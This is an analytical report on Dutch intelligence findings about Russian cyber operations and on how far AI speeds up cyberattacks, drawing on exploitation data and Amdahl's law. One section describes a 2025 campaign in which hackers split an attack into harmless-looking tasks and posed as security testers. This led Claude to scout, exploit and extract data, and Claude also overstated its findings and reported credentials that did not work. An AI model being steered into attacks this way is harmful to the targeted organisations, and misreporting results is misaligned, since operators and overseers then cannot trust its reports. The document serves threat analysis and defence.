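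In July 2025 the Dutch services wrote that they had not yet seen agents of this kind working in the Netherlands. They have since disclosed the test parcels and the case of the minor who mapped embassy networks for a pro-Russian group. The parcels dated from 2024, so by July 2025 the services either had not established how they were sent or were not ready to disclose it.

### Espionage and the purchase of technology

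The MIVD writes that espionage is still central to the work of the Russian services, which use both people and technical means to obtain strategic secrets, knowledge and technology. With fewer diplomatic posts available, intelligence officers can pose as businesspeople or academics instead of diplomats. Russia is also interested in the many international organisations based in the Netherlands. Along NATO's eastern border, Russian services collect information on the alliance's military capabilities, which makes them a threat to Dutch soldiers serving there.

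The Russian services also help the arms industry buy what it needs abroad by looking for technology and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These purchases let Russia get around some Western sanctions. Dutch companies with advanced technology can therefore interest Russian buyers even if they make no weapons.

The MIVD names the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China as countries through which Russia and Iran divert strategic goods, so an export that looks like an ordinary sale to a company in one of them can end up in Russia. The MIVD investigates who buys these goods and how, and shares its findings with partners that can block a purchase. In 2025 the MIVD and AIVD several times stopped equipment for research related to weapons of mass destruction from reaching countries of concern, but the MIVD does not say whether any of it was bound for Russia.

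Sanctions on Russia have had mixed results. Russia can still produce weapons on a large scale and develop new ones, but sanctions and the departure of skilled staff have badly hurt its space technology. It does not have enough reconnaissance satellites of its own to find targets far behind the front as quickly as it would like, and it buys satellites and images from Chinese companies.

### Drones and undersea cables

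In 2025 the MIVD and AIVD received a growing number of reports of drones near airports, military sites and critical infrastructure. The MIVD writes that Russian involvement is hard to establish and that it usually cannot confirm it. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer that the increase had occurred in October and November 2025 and had not continued in 2026. She thought such incidents fitted the pattern of the Russian threat, but said they were difficult to investigate because the authorities seldom get hold of a drone.

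The AIVD and MIVD report that in several incidents it was difficult to establish whether there had been a drone at all. Where people had seen a real drone, the services could not identify the person flying it, so they could not show a link to Russia. Searches of ships have not helped much either. In May 2025 inspectors boarded the HAV Dolphin, a cargo ship with an entirely Russian crew, after reports that it had launched drones over the North Sea and the Baltic, but they found no evidence. They also found none on the Lauga, a Russian cargo ship near which observers had seen seven drones off the German island of Borkum.

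Damage to seabed cables raises a similar problem. In January 2025 the anchor of the ship Vezhen damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia, and Swedish investigators concluded that it was not sabotage. In other Baltic cases, the cause was still undetermined when the AIVD and MIVD wrote their joint publication. The Record's *Russia stepping up hybrid attacks, preparing for long standoff with West* reports that officials in several European countries had become more confident that the incidents were accidents.

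The Dutch services have established that Russia is mapping infrastructure in the North Sea and elsewhere. They fear that it could later use this knowledge for sabotage, but they know of no sabotage of cables in Dutch waters. The evidence for the mapping is stronger than the evidence that Russia flew the drones over Dutch airports or cut the Baltic cables.

### The comparison with China

The MIVD calls Russia the greatest threat to Europe because Russia is waging a war there and using sabotage, espionage and cyberattacks against the countries that support Ukraine. That ranking does not mean that Russian hackers are the most skilled. The MIVD thinks China is probably level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities, and it makes no similar assessment of Russia. Russia's capabilities could grow considerably, with or without AI, and still fall short of China's. The service also thinks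 that China can now combine hacking with military operations more easily. Chinese hackers persistently spy on the Western defence industry, and the MIVD estimates that defenders probably detect and stop only a limited share of their operations against Dutch interests. Deutsch lists China's support for Russia's war among the reasons the MIVD gave for urging Europe to take more responsibility for its own security.

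## Which Russian cyber operations had the Dutch services seen?

By April 2026 the AIVD and MIVD had disclosed a few Russian cyber operations that affected the Netherlands. In one, hackers stole the national police's address book, and in another, a minor scouted the networks of embassies in The Hague. If the MIVD's remark about AI is based on attacks it has seen, an outsider would first look for signs of AI use in these cases.

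### Service hackers and state-supported groups

Some Russian cyber actors have direct ties to the country's intelligence services, which are the GRU (military intelligence), the SVR (foreign intelligence) and the FSB (the main security service). One such actor is the GRU's unit 29155. In September 2024 the MIVD and partner services warned that the unit's hackers were trying to monitor and disrupt Western aid to Ukraine. The unit also has a record of physical sabotage, and the MIVD thinks the hackers may be supporting such sabotage. Several countries have linked the unit to the 2018 poisoning of the former GRU officer Sergei Skripal. The European Union sanctioned the unit in December 2024.

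Many of the pro-Russian attackers outside the Russian services call themselves hacktivists, people who hack as a form of protest. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025*, the annual cybersecurity assessment by the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV), reports that the AIVD and MIVD found some degree of Russian government support for every pro-Russian hacktivist group they had examined. "Some degree" could mean anything from protection against prosecution to a list of targets, and the finding applies only to the groups that the Dutch services chose to examine.

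Hackers in the intelligence services mostly steal information and try to stay unnoticed. State-supported groups more often cause visible disruption, for example through DDoS attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that visitors cannot reach it. During the 2024 European elections, such groups attacked the websites of Dutch political parties and public transport companies. The division isn't strict, since the MIVD also links unit 29155 to cyber sabotage in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion.

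The MIVD says the number of Russian cyber actors is still growing. A year earlier, it traced the increase to the start of the war with Ukraine and described a programme in which private companies work alongside the government. It gives no number in either annual report. An intelligence service that assigns more people to Russian hackers will also discover more groups, so some of the reported growth may come from better detection.

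### The sabotage attack of 2024

In 2024 a state-supported group attacked the digital control system of a public facility in the Netherlands. A control system operates physical equipment, such as pumps or gates, so an attacker who takes it over can do more than steal data. The attack had minimal impact. The MIVD has not named the facility or the group, or explained how the attackers got in or how it identified them.

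The MIVD wrote that, as far as it knew, this was the first time such a group had carried out a cyber sabotage attack on a control system of this type in the Netherlands. Later accounts broadened the claim. The NCTV called it the first time the Netherlands had fallen victim to deliberate cyber sabotage by a Russian state-supported group, without limiting the claim to control systems. The Star's *Russia is upping hybrid attacks against Europe, Dutch intelligence says* (2025) kept the reference to the control system but attributed the attack to "Russian hackers", which could also mean the intelligence services.

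The MIVD saw a separate operation against Dutch critical infrastructure that year, possibly in preparation for sabotage. The target reacted quickly and the hackers failed to get into its network. The MIVD does not mention automation or AI in its account of either operation.

Similar attacks in Denmark and Norway had more effect. According to the NCTV's timeline, pro-Russian hackers left customers of a Danish water company without water in December 2024 and altered the flow of water at a Norwegian dam in April 2025.

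Ukraine remains the main target of Russian cyber sabotage, which has hit its logistics sector and energy supply. Early in the war, Russian hackers used many wipers, which are programs that erase a computer's data. They have since shifted towards espionage, including exploiting flaws in phone apps to locate soldiers and equipment for the army to attack. According to the MIVD, however, some Russian actors are investing in the means to carry out sabotage later. The small amount of damage in the Netherlands is therefore weak evidence of what Russian hackers could do if they focused on the country.

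### LAUNDRY BEAR and the police breach

On 23 September 2024 hackers used a stolen session cookie to get into the account of a Dutch police employee, according to The Record's *Dutch intelligence unmasks previously unknown Russian hacking group 'Laundry Bear'*. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser after someone logs in, so that they don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies it can pass for that user without the password. The Dutch services think an infostealer, a type of malware that collects login data, may have taken the cookie from the employee's browser, and that the hackers then bought it on a criminal forum.

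The hackers took the Global Address List, the directory of work-related contact details in the police e-mail system. Polskie Radio's *Dutch spies blame new Russia-linked hackers for raids on police and NATO* (2025) reported that some 63,000 officers were affected. The services could not establish whether the hackers had taken anything else. An address list gives hackers thousands of real account names to try passwords on. The MIVD thinks the group picked the police because the opportunity arose. The group usually targets defence ministries, armed forces and arms suppliers.

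The police's High Tech Crime Team began an investigation straight after the breach. Meanwhile, the AIVD and MIVD traced the breach to LAUNDRY BEAR. *Developments surrounding data breach at Dutch police* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces a police statement that the team had made part of the group's digital infrastructure inaccessible.

Naming the group was a political decision. According to the AIVD's *Beslisnota attributie nieuwe Russische actor* (2025), a note to the interior minister, the council in which ministers discuss security and intelligence approved the attribution on 14 May 2025, and the services planned to announce it on 27 May. The interior and defence ministers then informed parliament in a letter, published by the Tweede Kamer as *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025). (The official print is dated 27 April, which must be a mistake,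 because the letter was still a draft when the AIVD wrote its note on 21 May.) The ministers wrote that the Russian state "very likely" supported the group and that the group's attacks were non-destructive and very probably meant for espionage. They attached a technical report so that other organisations could look for the group in their own networks.

Microsoft, which calls the group Void Blizzard, had worked with the Dutch services on the case and published its own findings the same day. According to Microsoft's *New Russia-affiliated actor Void Blizzard targets critical sectors for espionage* (2025), the group had been active since at least April 2024 and had broken into Ukrainian organisations in education, transport and defence. The Dutch services thought it was looking for information about the production and purchase of military equipment and about Western arms deliveries to Ukraine.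 The group also attacked companies whose technology Russia has trouble buying because of sanctions, and IT providers that could offer a way into their customers' networks.

The group's methods were simple, and The Stack's *New Russian threat actor seen plundering NATO member email accounts* (2025) pointed out that the hackers needed no exotic malware or zero-days. The group bought stolen login data and used password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. In April 2025 it also began to use spearphishing. It sent more than 20 non-governmental organisations in Europe and the United States a fake invitation to a defence conference. The attached PDF contained a QR code that led to a copy of Microsoft's login page at a misspelt address. There, Evilginx, a tool freely available since 2017, captured the victim's password and session cookies.

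The Dutch services thought that the group very probably kept to the Microsoft accounts it had already broken into and did not try to reach the networks behind them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft, Dutch security agencies lift veil on Laundry Bear cyber espionage group* quotes their conclusion that this helped the group escape system administrators' notice for a long time.

It is less clear who runs LAUNDRY BEAR. The Dutch services saw similarities with APT28, the hackers of the GRU's unit 26165, but judged the two to be separate. A week earlier the MIVD had co-signed an advisory about APT28, published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025). It describes more than two years of espionage with known techniques such as password spraying and spearphishing. The Dutch armed forces, ministries and companies were among the direct and indirect targets. Lab52's *Some thoughts about Laundry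 Bear* (2025), written by analysts at a private security company, considers a link between LAUNDRY BEAR and the GRU probable. It puts the chance that LAUNDRY BEAR is a new group at about even, because many other hackers use the same simple techniques.

Their doubt also affects the MIVD's statement that the number of Russian cyber actors is growing. *Russian bears in cyberspace*, by the Estonian authority RIA, treats LAUNDRY BEAR as a new group that emerged in 2025, although it had already been active for at least a year. If LAUNDRY BEAR turned out to be part of a known GRU unit, it would have added a new name without increasing the number of groups.

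The MIVD wrote in April 2026 that LAUNDRY BEAR had continued its activities after being publicly exposed. In July the Dutch services, the American National Security Agency and others blamed the group for hacking Zimbra mail servers, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian hacker group known as Laundry Bear hacks Zimbra mail servers* (2026). The victims included many defence companies, subcontractors and IT providers in Western countries, but none in the Netherlands.

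### What the services inferred from the group's speed

The Dutch technical report of May 2025 contains the closest public parallel to the MIVD's later remark about AI. In a passage quoted by The Stack, the services said that LAUNDRY BEAR operates "at a rapid pace" and that they therefore considered it "highly probable" that the group used "some level of automation". They added that the automation seemed efficiently organised and that the group's methods led to many successful break-ins.

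In 2025 the services inferred from the group's speed that it automated its work. In the April 2026 passage, the MIVD gave automation as a reason why Russian hackers are fast. That explanation would be circular if speed was still its only evidence of automation. The MIVD may have had better evidence by then, for instance from the hackers' own servers, but it has not published any.

The inference is reasonable, because a group that copies large numbers of mailboxes from many organisations in a short time is unlikely to be opening them by hand. However, a larger staff or a plentiful supply of stolen passwords could explain some of the speed. Speed alone also does not show whether the automation involves AI, because an ordinary script can send requests just as fast.

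Microsoft was more specific about what the group automated, writing that after breaking into an account the hackers "likely" automate the bulk collection of e-mail and files. Microsoft runs the cloud services involved, so it may have seen the pattern of requests directly, and it did not base its claim on the group's pace. The hackers use Exchange Online and Microsoft Graph, interfaces that let programs read mail and files on a user's behalf. A script can list every mailbox the stolen account may open, including colleagues' mailboxes that the user has permission to read, and then download them in turn. The steps are the same for each victim, so the hackers would not need an AI model to carry them out.

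Lab52 went further than the Dutch services and called some automation "almost certain". But its analysts based that judgement on the Dutch and Microsoft publications, so it is not a third source of evidence.

Microsoft does not mention AI in its description of how the group works, and neither do The Stack, The Record or Lab52 in their accounts of the Dutch findings. What is publicly known about LAUNDRY BEAR supports the MIVD's point about automation, at least for this one group and mainly for one stage of its attacks. If the MIVD was also referring to this group when it wrote about AI, it must have learned something about the group that these accounts do not contain.

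### The NATO summit and the embassies

The NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025 was an obvious occasion for Russian hackers to show that they could attack quickly and on a large scale. According to the NCTV, pro-Russian hackers carried out a DDoS campaign against Dutch organisations, but its impact was very limited. There were also some disruptions in transport and telecommunications, which the organisations involved said had nothing to do with cybersecurity. All the incidents fitted scenarios that the Dutch cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, had already drawn up with its partners.

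The NCTV added that even small and common disruptions get a lot of attention at such an event, which can make the threat look larger than it is. That caution also applies to reports of AI-driven attacks. The summit is only limited evidence against the MIVD's view that Russian capabilities are growing, because the defenders had prepared for months of possible trouble and a DDoS campaign does not show how good Russia's spies are. A successful espionage operation against the delegations might have gone unnoticed.

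Some DDoS attacks earlier that year were more serious. Between January and March 2025, four of them made DigiD, the system Dutch people use to log in to government services, unavailable for an hour or more. Logius, the agency that runs DigiD, said these attacks adapted to its defences faster than earlier ones. That could indicate better automation, but nobody has established who was responsible, so the attacks are not evidence about Russia.

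More is known about NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that has carried out many DDoS attacks on countries that support Ukraine, including the Netherlands. In an international operation, police forces arrested two people, took more than a hundred of the group's servers offline and warned over a thousand of its supporters. The group formed new alliances with other pro-Russian hackers and carried on. The scale of its attacks came at least partly from its servers and supporters.

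The minor who mapped the networks of embassies and other organisations in The Hague also did so for a pro-Russian hacktivist group. Mapping a network means finding out what equipment it uses and where someone might get in, which can help someone prepare for espionage or sabotage. The MIVD does not report that anyone broke into a network or stole anything. It writes that stopping the activity in time prevented something worse, but does not say what the group had planned.

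The MIVD's account of the case also does not name the group, say when the mapping took place or describe the equipment. It refers to arrests in the plural, which suggests that the police detained more than one person, although it describes the actions of only one. It does not mention automation or AI. The group apparently found it easiest to have a young person in the Netherlands do the work, much as the Russian services recruit low-level agents for physical sabotage.

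### The campaign against Signal and WhatsApp accounts

In 2025 the AIVD and MIVD discovered that Russian hackers were trying to get into many Signal and WhatsApp accounts belonging to dignitaries, military personnel and civil servants around the world. The services published an advisory on 9 March 2026, and DutchNews.nl's *Russian hackers are targeting private Signal and Whatsapp chats* (2026) reported the same day that the victims included Dutch government employees. The MIVD confirmed in its annual report that the hackers had gained access to several of these employees' accounts.

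Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The hackers got around the encryption by deceiving users. The method the services saw most often was to pose as a Signal support chatbot and ask the target for verification codes. With the codes, the hackers could take over the account. The victim's contacts might then send messages to the hackers while thinking they were still writing to a colleague.

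The hackers pretended to be a chatbot, but the AIVD and MIVD have not reported that they used an AI model to do so. A person could have typed the messages, or a simple program could have sent the same text to everyone. An AI model could help write such messages in many languages or keep a conversation going.

The defence and interior ministers, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Heerma, informed parliament of the campaign in a letter and presented this as a public attribution. It was less precise than in the case of LAUNDRY BEAR. The AIVD blames "Russian state hackers", and the MIVD's annual report refers to a single Russian cyber actor without naming it or its parent service. The services wanted above all to help people recognise the messages, and in their advisory they tell Signal users how to spot contacts whose accounts someone else may have taken over. In June 2026 the defence minister told the Tweede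 Kamer that the campaign was still going on.

The services disclosed another espionage campaign on 10 July 2026, after the annual report had come out. AIVD and MIVD's *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* (2026) reported that at least one Russian intelligence service was systematically spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries and Ukraine. According to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*, the hackers wanted to follow NATO's military transport and find Ukrainian troops for the Russian army to attack. A service watching many cameras would have far more footage than people could easily view, so AI would be useful for reviewing it. That is a reason to look for AI in future disclosures, though it is not evidence that Russia was using it.

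### Which of the cases involve AI?

None of the operations that the Dutch services had disclosed by the time of the annual report has been publicly linked to AI. The only published judgement that the hackers automated their work concerns LAUNDRY BEAR. The NCTV wrote in its 2025 assessment that attackers can use generative AI to make attacks easier and larger, but it described this as a general development and did not apply it to LAUNDRY BEAR or the sabotage attack.

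The hackers may have used AI even though these accounts don't mention it. Investigators of a break-in usually find login records, malicious files and messages. They can see that someone tried a thousand passwords, but often can't tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the script that tried them. A fake support message also looks the same to the recipient in either case. To learn which tools the hackers used, investigators would need to find a program that contacts an AI model while it runs, get access to the hackers' own computers, or obtain records from the company that provides the model.

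## Which parts of a cyberattack can AI speed up, and by how much?

Press coverage of the MIVD's warning added that AI cuts hours of hacking work to seconds and lets hackers attack more targets at once. This could mean that one step of an attack is faster, that a whole operation is faster, or that a group can attack more organisations with the same staff. These are separate claims, because a step can become a hundred times faster while the whole operation becomes only twice as fast, and a group can attack more targets even if no operation gets faster.

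### The stages of an attack

Public threat reports divide an intrusion into stages. MITRE ATT&CK, the scheme analysts use most, has 14 categories, but five stages are enough here: choosing targets, finding a weakness or deceiving a person, gaining access, moving through the network, and sorting what is stolen. Hackers may repeat or skip stages. LAUNDRY BEAR, for example, very probably skipped moving through the network and kept to the accounts it had broken into.

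Scripts have long helped hackers choose targets by scanning the internet for a certain type of device or collecting e-mail addresses from websites. A language model can read the text a script collects, such as a press release about an arms contract, and suggest which companies and employees to look at. People still decide what the hackers are after, and in a state operation the intelligence service usually makes that decision.

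Hackers already use scanners that compare the software on a machine with lists of known flaws. Language models can also read program code and look for flaws that are not on any list, but someone has to check the results because models sometimes report flaws that do not exist. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025) reviews research on AI in authorised test attacks. The benefit researchers mentioned most often was that AI speeds up the time-consuming parts. But many AI scanning methods try everything, while human testers probe more selectively and discreetly, so a hacker who uses these methods to save time may be easier to detect.

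Ordinary software can send the same deceptive message to thousands of people. A language model can write a different message for each of them, in their own language. The *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, describes a China-linked group that likely used a language model this way in October 2025, writing in five languages under various invented identities. The evidence was the pace and variety of the messages and some incoherent decisions. The incoherent decisions are the more useful clue, because a script can also send messages quickly. People still choose whom to deceive and what to do with the access they get.

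AI may do little to speed up the break-in itself. An ordinary script can already try a stolen password or run a prepared attack on a known flaw in seconds. A model is more useful when the attempt fails, because it can read the error message and change the script. Hackers may still want a person to decide whether to go ahead, since a clumsy attempt can alert the target.

Moving through a network is harder to script because every network is different. AI agents, which are models that use software tools in a loop and choose their own next action, can adapt to what they find. Few hackers seem to have used AI for this so far, according to Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). They studied 832 accounts that their employer Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69%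 had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network. In the second half of the period, use for phishing and building tools fell somewhat, while use for finding accounts inside a network and automating data theft rose. The study covers only people who used Claude, were caught and left enough detail to analyse, so it is better evidence of what hackers use AI models for than of how many hackers use them.

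At the last stage, scripts can copy mailboxes and search them for keywords, but a language model can also translate and summarise thousands of e-mails and rank them by importance. This may be the most valuable change for an intelligence service, because reading stolen material used to take linguists and analysts. An analyst still has to check anything important against the original, because the model's output may be wrong.

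### From a faster step to a faster operation

In an invented example, a group needs 40 staff hours to break into one organisation and collect what it wants. AI can do half of that work 100 times faster, which cuts those 20 hours to 12 minutes. The other 20 hours are unchanged, so the operation now takes 20 hours and 12 minutes. With 400 staff hours, the group can now attack about 20 organisations instead of 10.

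The general formula for the speed-up of the whole operation is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 100, which gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the result can never exceed 1 / (1 − p). If AI turned every hour of that work into a single second, s would be 3,600 and the operation would still be just under twice as fast. A tenfold gain would require AI to speed up more than 90% of the work.

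If half of the work goes from "hours to seconds", the whole attack therefore becomes about twice as fast. Some steps speed up that much. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared five language models with human experts at drawing attack graphs, which are diagrams of the routes an intruder could take through a system. The slowest models took 27 to 41 seconds and were still about a hundred times faster than the experts. The more expensive models also drew better graphs. The hundredfold speedup is a measured value of s for one analysis task, and the test didn't involve a break-in.

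The share p is harder to measure, because it depends on where hackers spend their time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) addresses this by looking for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most resources. It draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, timelines of past break-ins and experts' estimates of the resources each stage takes. Under the formula, a modest gain at a bottleneck can save much more time than making a short stage almost instant.

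The number of organisations a group can attack depends on how much staff time each operation needs, rather than how long it takes from start to finish. Suppose that AI in the invented example is no faster than people but can do its half of the work unsupervised. Each operation still takes 40 hours, but only 20 of them need staff, so the group can again attack 20 organisations with 400 staff hours.

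In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts disagreed about whether AI would let a group attempt more attacks each year. Those who expected an increase argued that AI speeds up finding flaws and writing attack programs, and lets more team members work in parallel. Others replied that people must still check the output, and that every extra attempt needs servers and increases the group's risk of being detected or identified. There was moderate agreement that weaker models bring real but limited gains. For the strongest models, the experts were deeply divided over whether faster technical work or these practical constraints would matter more.

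More attempts do not bring proportionally more successes. CERT-EU found that phishing, especially by e-mail, had little success in 2025 relative to the number of attempts.

One measure of criminal hacking fell from hours to seconds, apparently without AI. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's malware during the break-in itself. A drop from hours to seconds is therefore not in itself a sign of AI, and this one is in the gap between two steps, not the length of an attack.

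### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of AI in a state operation. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

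The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. The hackers also posed as employees of a security company doing defensive tests. Claude scouted the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote programs to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted. It did most of this with freely available security tools.

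Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The AI needed so little attention that one operator could oversee several attacks. Anthropic also wrote that the scouting took a fraction of the time a human team would have needed, but it gave no figure for such a team. The published times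 are therefore better evidence of AI letting a group attack more targets than of AI making each attack faster.

Anthropic derived its estimate of 80 to 90% from the tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, so it is not a reliable value for p. Using it as p would cap the gain at five to ten times, but software that sends several requests a second will account for most of the activity even if the few human decisions took the most time and skill. In the CyberScoop article *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. He also said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. A group has to build the framework only once, so that work makes up a smaller share of the total with each new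 target.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to Klein, the hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which suggests that the pace still depended partly on people.

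Some published figures were too high. Anthropic first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number it targeted.

Several specialists doubted how much the case proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could look for, and that the techniques were standard ones defenders could already detect. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done equally well. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor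 at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. In the same article, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, agreed that the attacks were trivial but thought it significant that AI had largely directed them.

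Wilkes and Easterly can both be right. The case shows that an AI model can run a sequence of known tools against real organisations while people check its work, but not how much time this saved, because nobody has published how long the same group, or a similar one, took without AI.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the same way of working among criminals, a lone activist and several suspected state groups, one of them Russian. In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample.

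One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Another hacker took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Chinese-speaking hackers had AI agents searching for unknown flaws even while they were away, which is hard to reconcile with the office hours seen in 2025. Anyone can now download frameworks that provide much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself, which removes a good part of the work Klein had called the hardest. These cases strengthen the claim about the number of targets, but again there are no figures for the same work done by people alone.

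### How soon attackers use a new flaw

When a maker or researcher publishes a software flaw, attackers can study the notice or the patch that repairs the flaw to work out how to exploit it. Defenders have to install the patch before attackers succeed. If AI were speeding up attacks in general, this is one of the places where the effect should show. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the research company VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* traces an average published by Google back to 2018. The security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) uses CISA's list of exploited flaws.

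| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google: mean time to exploitation | 63 days (2018); −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |
| Garrity: median time from publication to first evidence of use | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity: share of exploited flaws in use by the day of publication | 28.93% (2025) | 23.43% (first half of 2026) |

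Google's figure is negative because, on average, attackers began using a flaw before a patch was available. These attackers had found the flaw themselves or obtained it from someone who had. A more negative average therefore does not mean that attackers got faster at turning a published notice into an attack. Most of the fall since 2018 also happened by 2024, before Anthropic saw hackers use AI agents to run large parts of an attack.

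Garrity's median is much longer because VulnCheck's list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use. The full edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks down the 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026. The first evidence of use dated from the day the flaw was published or earlier for 23% of them, from within the following month for another 15%, and from more than a year later for about 30%.

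Faster attacks may explain only part of the fall from 120 to 80 days. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in six months, which by itself would make the flaws on the list newer. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 and 194 in the figures Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. If AI had made it much easier to turn a notice into an attack, that number should have risen. It may still rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later.

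Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same rate as for all flaws published in that period. So far, then, AI has added more to the number of known flaws than to the number that attackers use.

Security companies make stronger claims. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, says attackers are using AI to cut the time it takes to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Verizon found that 31% of the breaches it studied began with a software flaw, which for the first time made flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute that change more to organisations falling behind with patches than to AI. Kutscher, whose company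 investigates break-ins, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

The headline figure in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) is that whole attacks are now four times faster. The company, which sells security products, based the report on more than 750 serious incidents. The report names AI as one cause, but also finds that attackers increasingly exploit stolen identities and trusted connections between organisations. By the formula, AI could be solely responsible only if it sped up steps that take at least three quarters of an attack's time, and none of the published figures shows that it does.

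Speed also matters less in espionage than in extortion. In the espionage and North Korean IT worker cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Hackers who plan to read a ministry's mail for four months gain little by getting in a few hours sooner, but they gain more if AI lets the same staff read the mail of several ministries.

### Where defenders gain the same speed

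Like spies, defenders have to search through large amounts of text, because after a break-in they must read many log entries to find out what happened. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that a language model had helped it reconstruct an incident in hours instead of days, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the Chinese campaign.

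AI also helps with monitoring. CERT-EU expanded its use of automation and AI in 2025 and could process more reports of malicious activity. It identified 174 malicious actors, up from 110 a year earlier, but said that part of the rise came from its own better monitoring.

Defenders are much slower at repair. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon data reported by SecurityWeek (2026). Organisations patched only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38%. AI can help find a flaw and write the patch, but an organisation also has to know where it uses the software, test whether the patch breaks anything and find a time to take the system offline. By the same formula, customers who take 43 days to install a patch are hardly any safer if the maker wrote it in an hour instead of two days.

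Attackers face fewer such delays, because they don't need to keep the target's systems running and one unpatched machine may be enough. Some authorities have therefore shortened their patching deadlines. Garrity notes that CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is particularly dangerous, for instance because attackers already use it or can automate the attack.

Finding more flaws can add to the delay. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that submissions to the US national vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026, the agency that runs it has prioritised flaws that attackers already use and software that matters most to the government. It still lists other flaws, but no longer schedules the extra analysis that helps organisations decide what to patch first. Matthijs van Amelsfort, the head of the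 Dutch cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL), responded to the same problem by stressing basic security. In the centre's announcement of the September 2026 joint statement, he said AI was automating the steps from finding flaws to exploiting them.

Nobody has yet measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* notes that there is no common measure of their speed and no comparable figure for people working without AI. Basic security helps regardless of speed, because a patch that closes a flaw to a human hacker also closes it to an AI agent. Most of the attacks are also familiar. Verizon and Anthropic found that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions they studied involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

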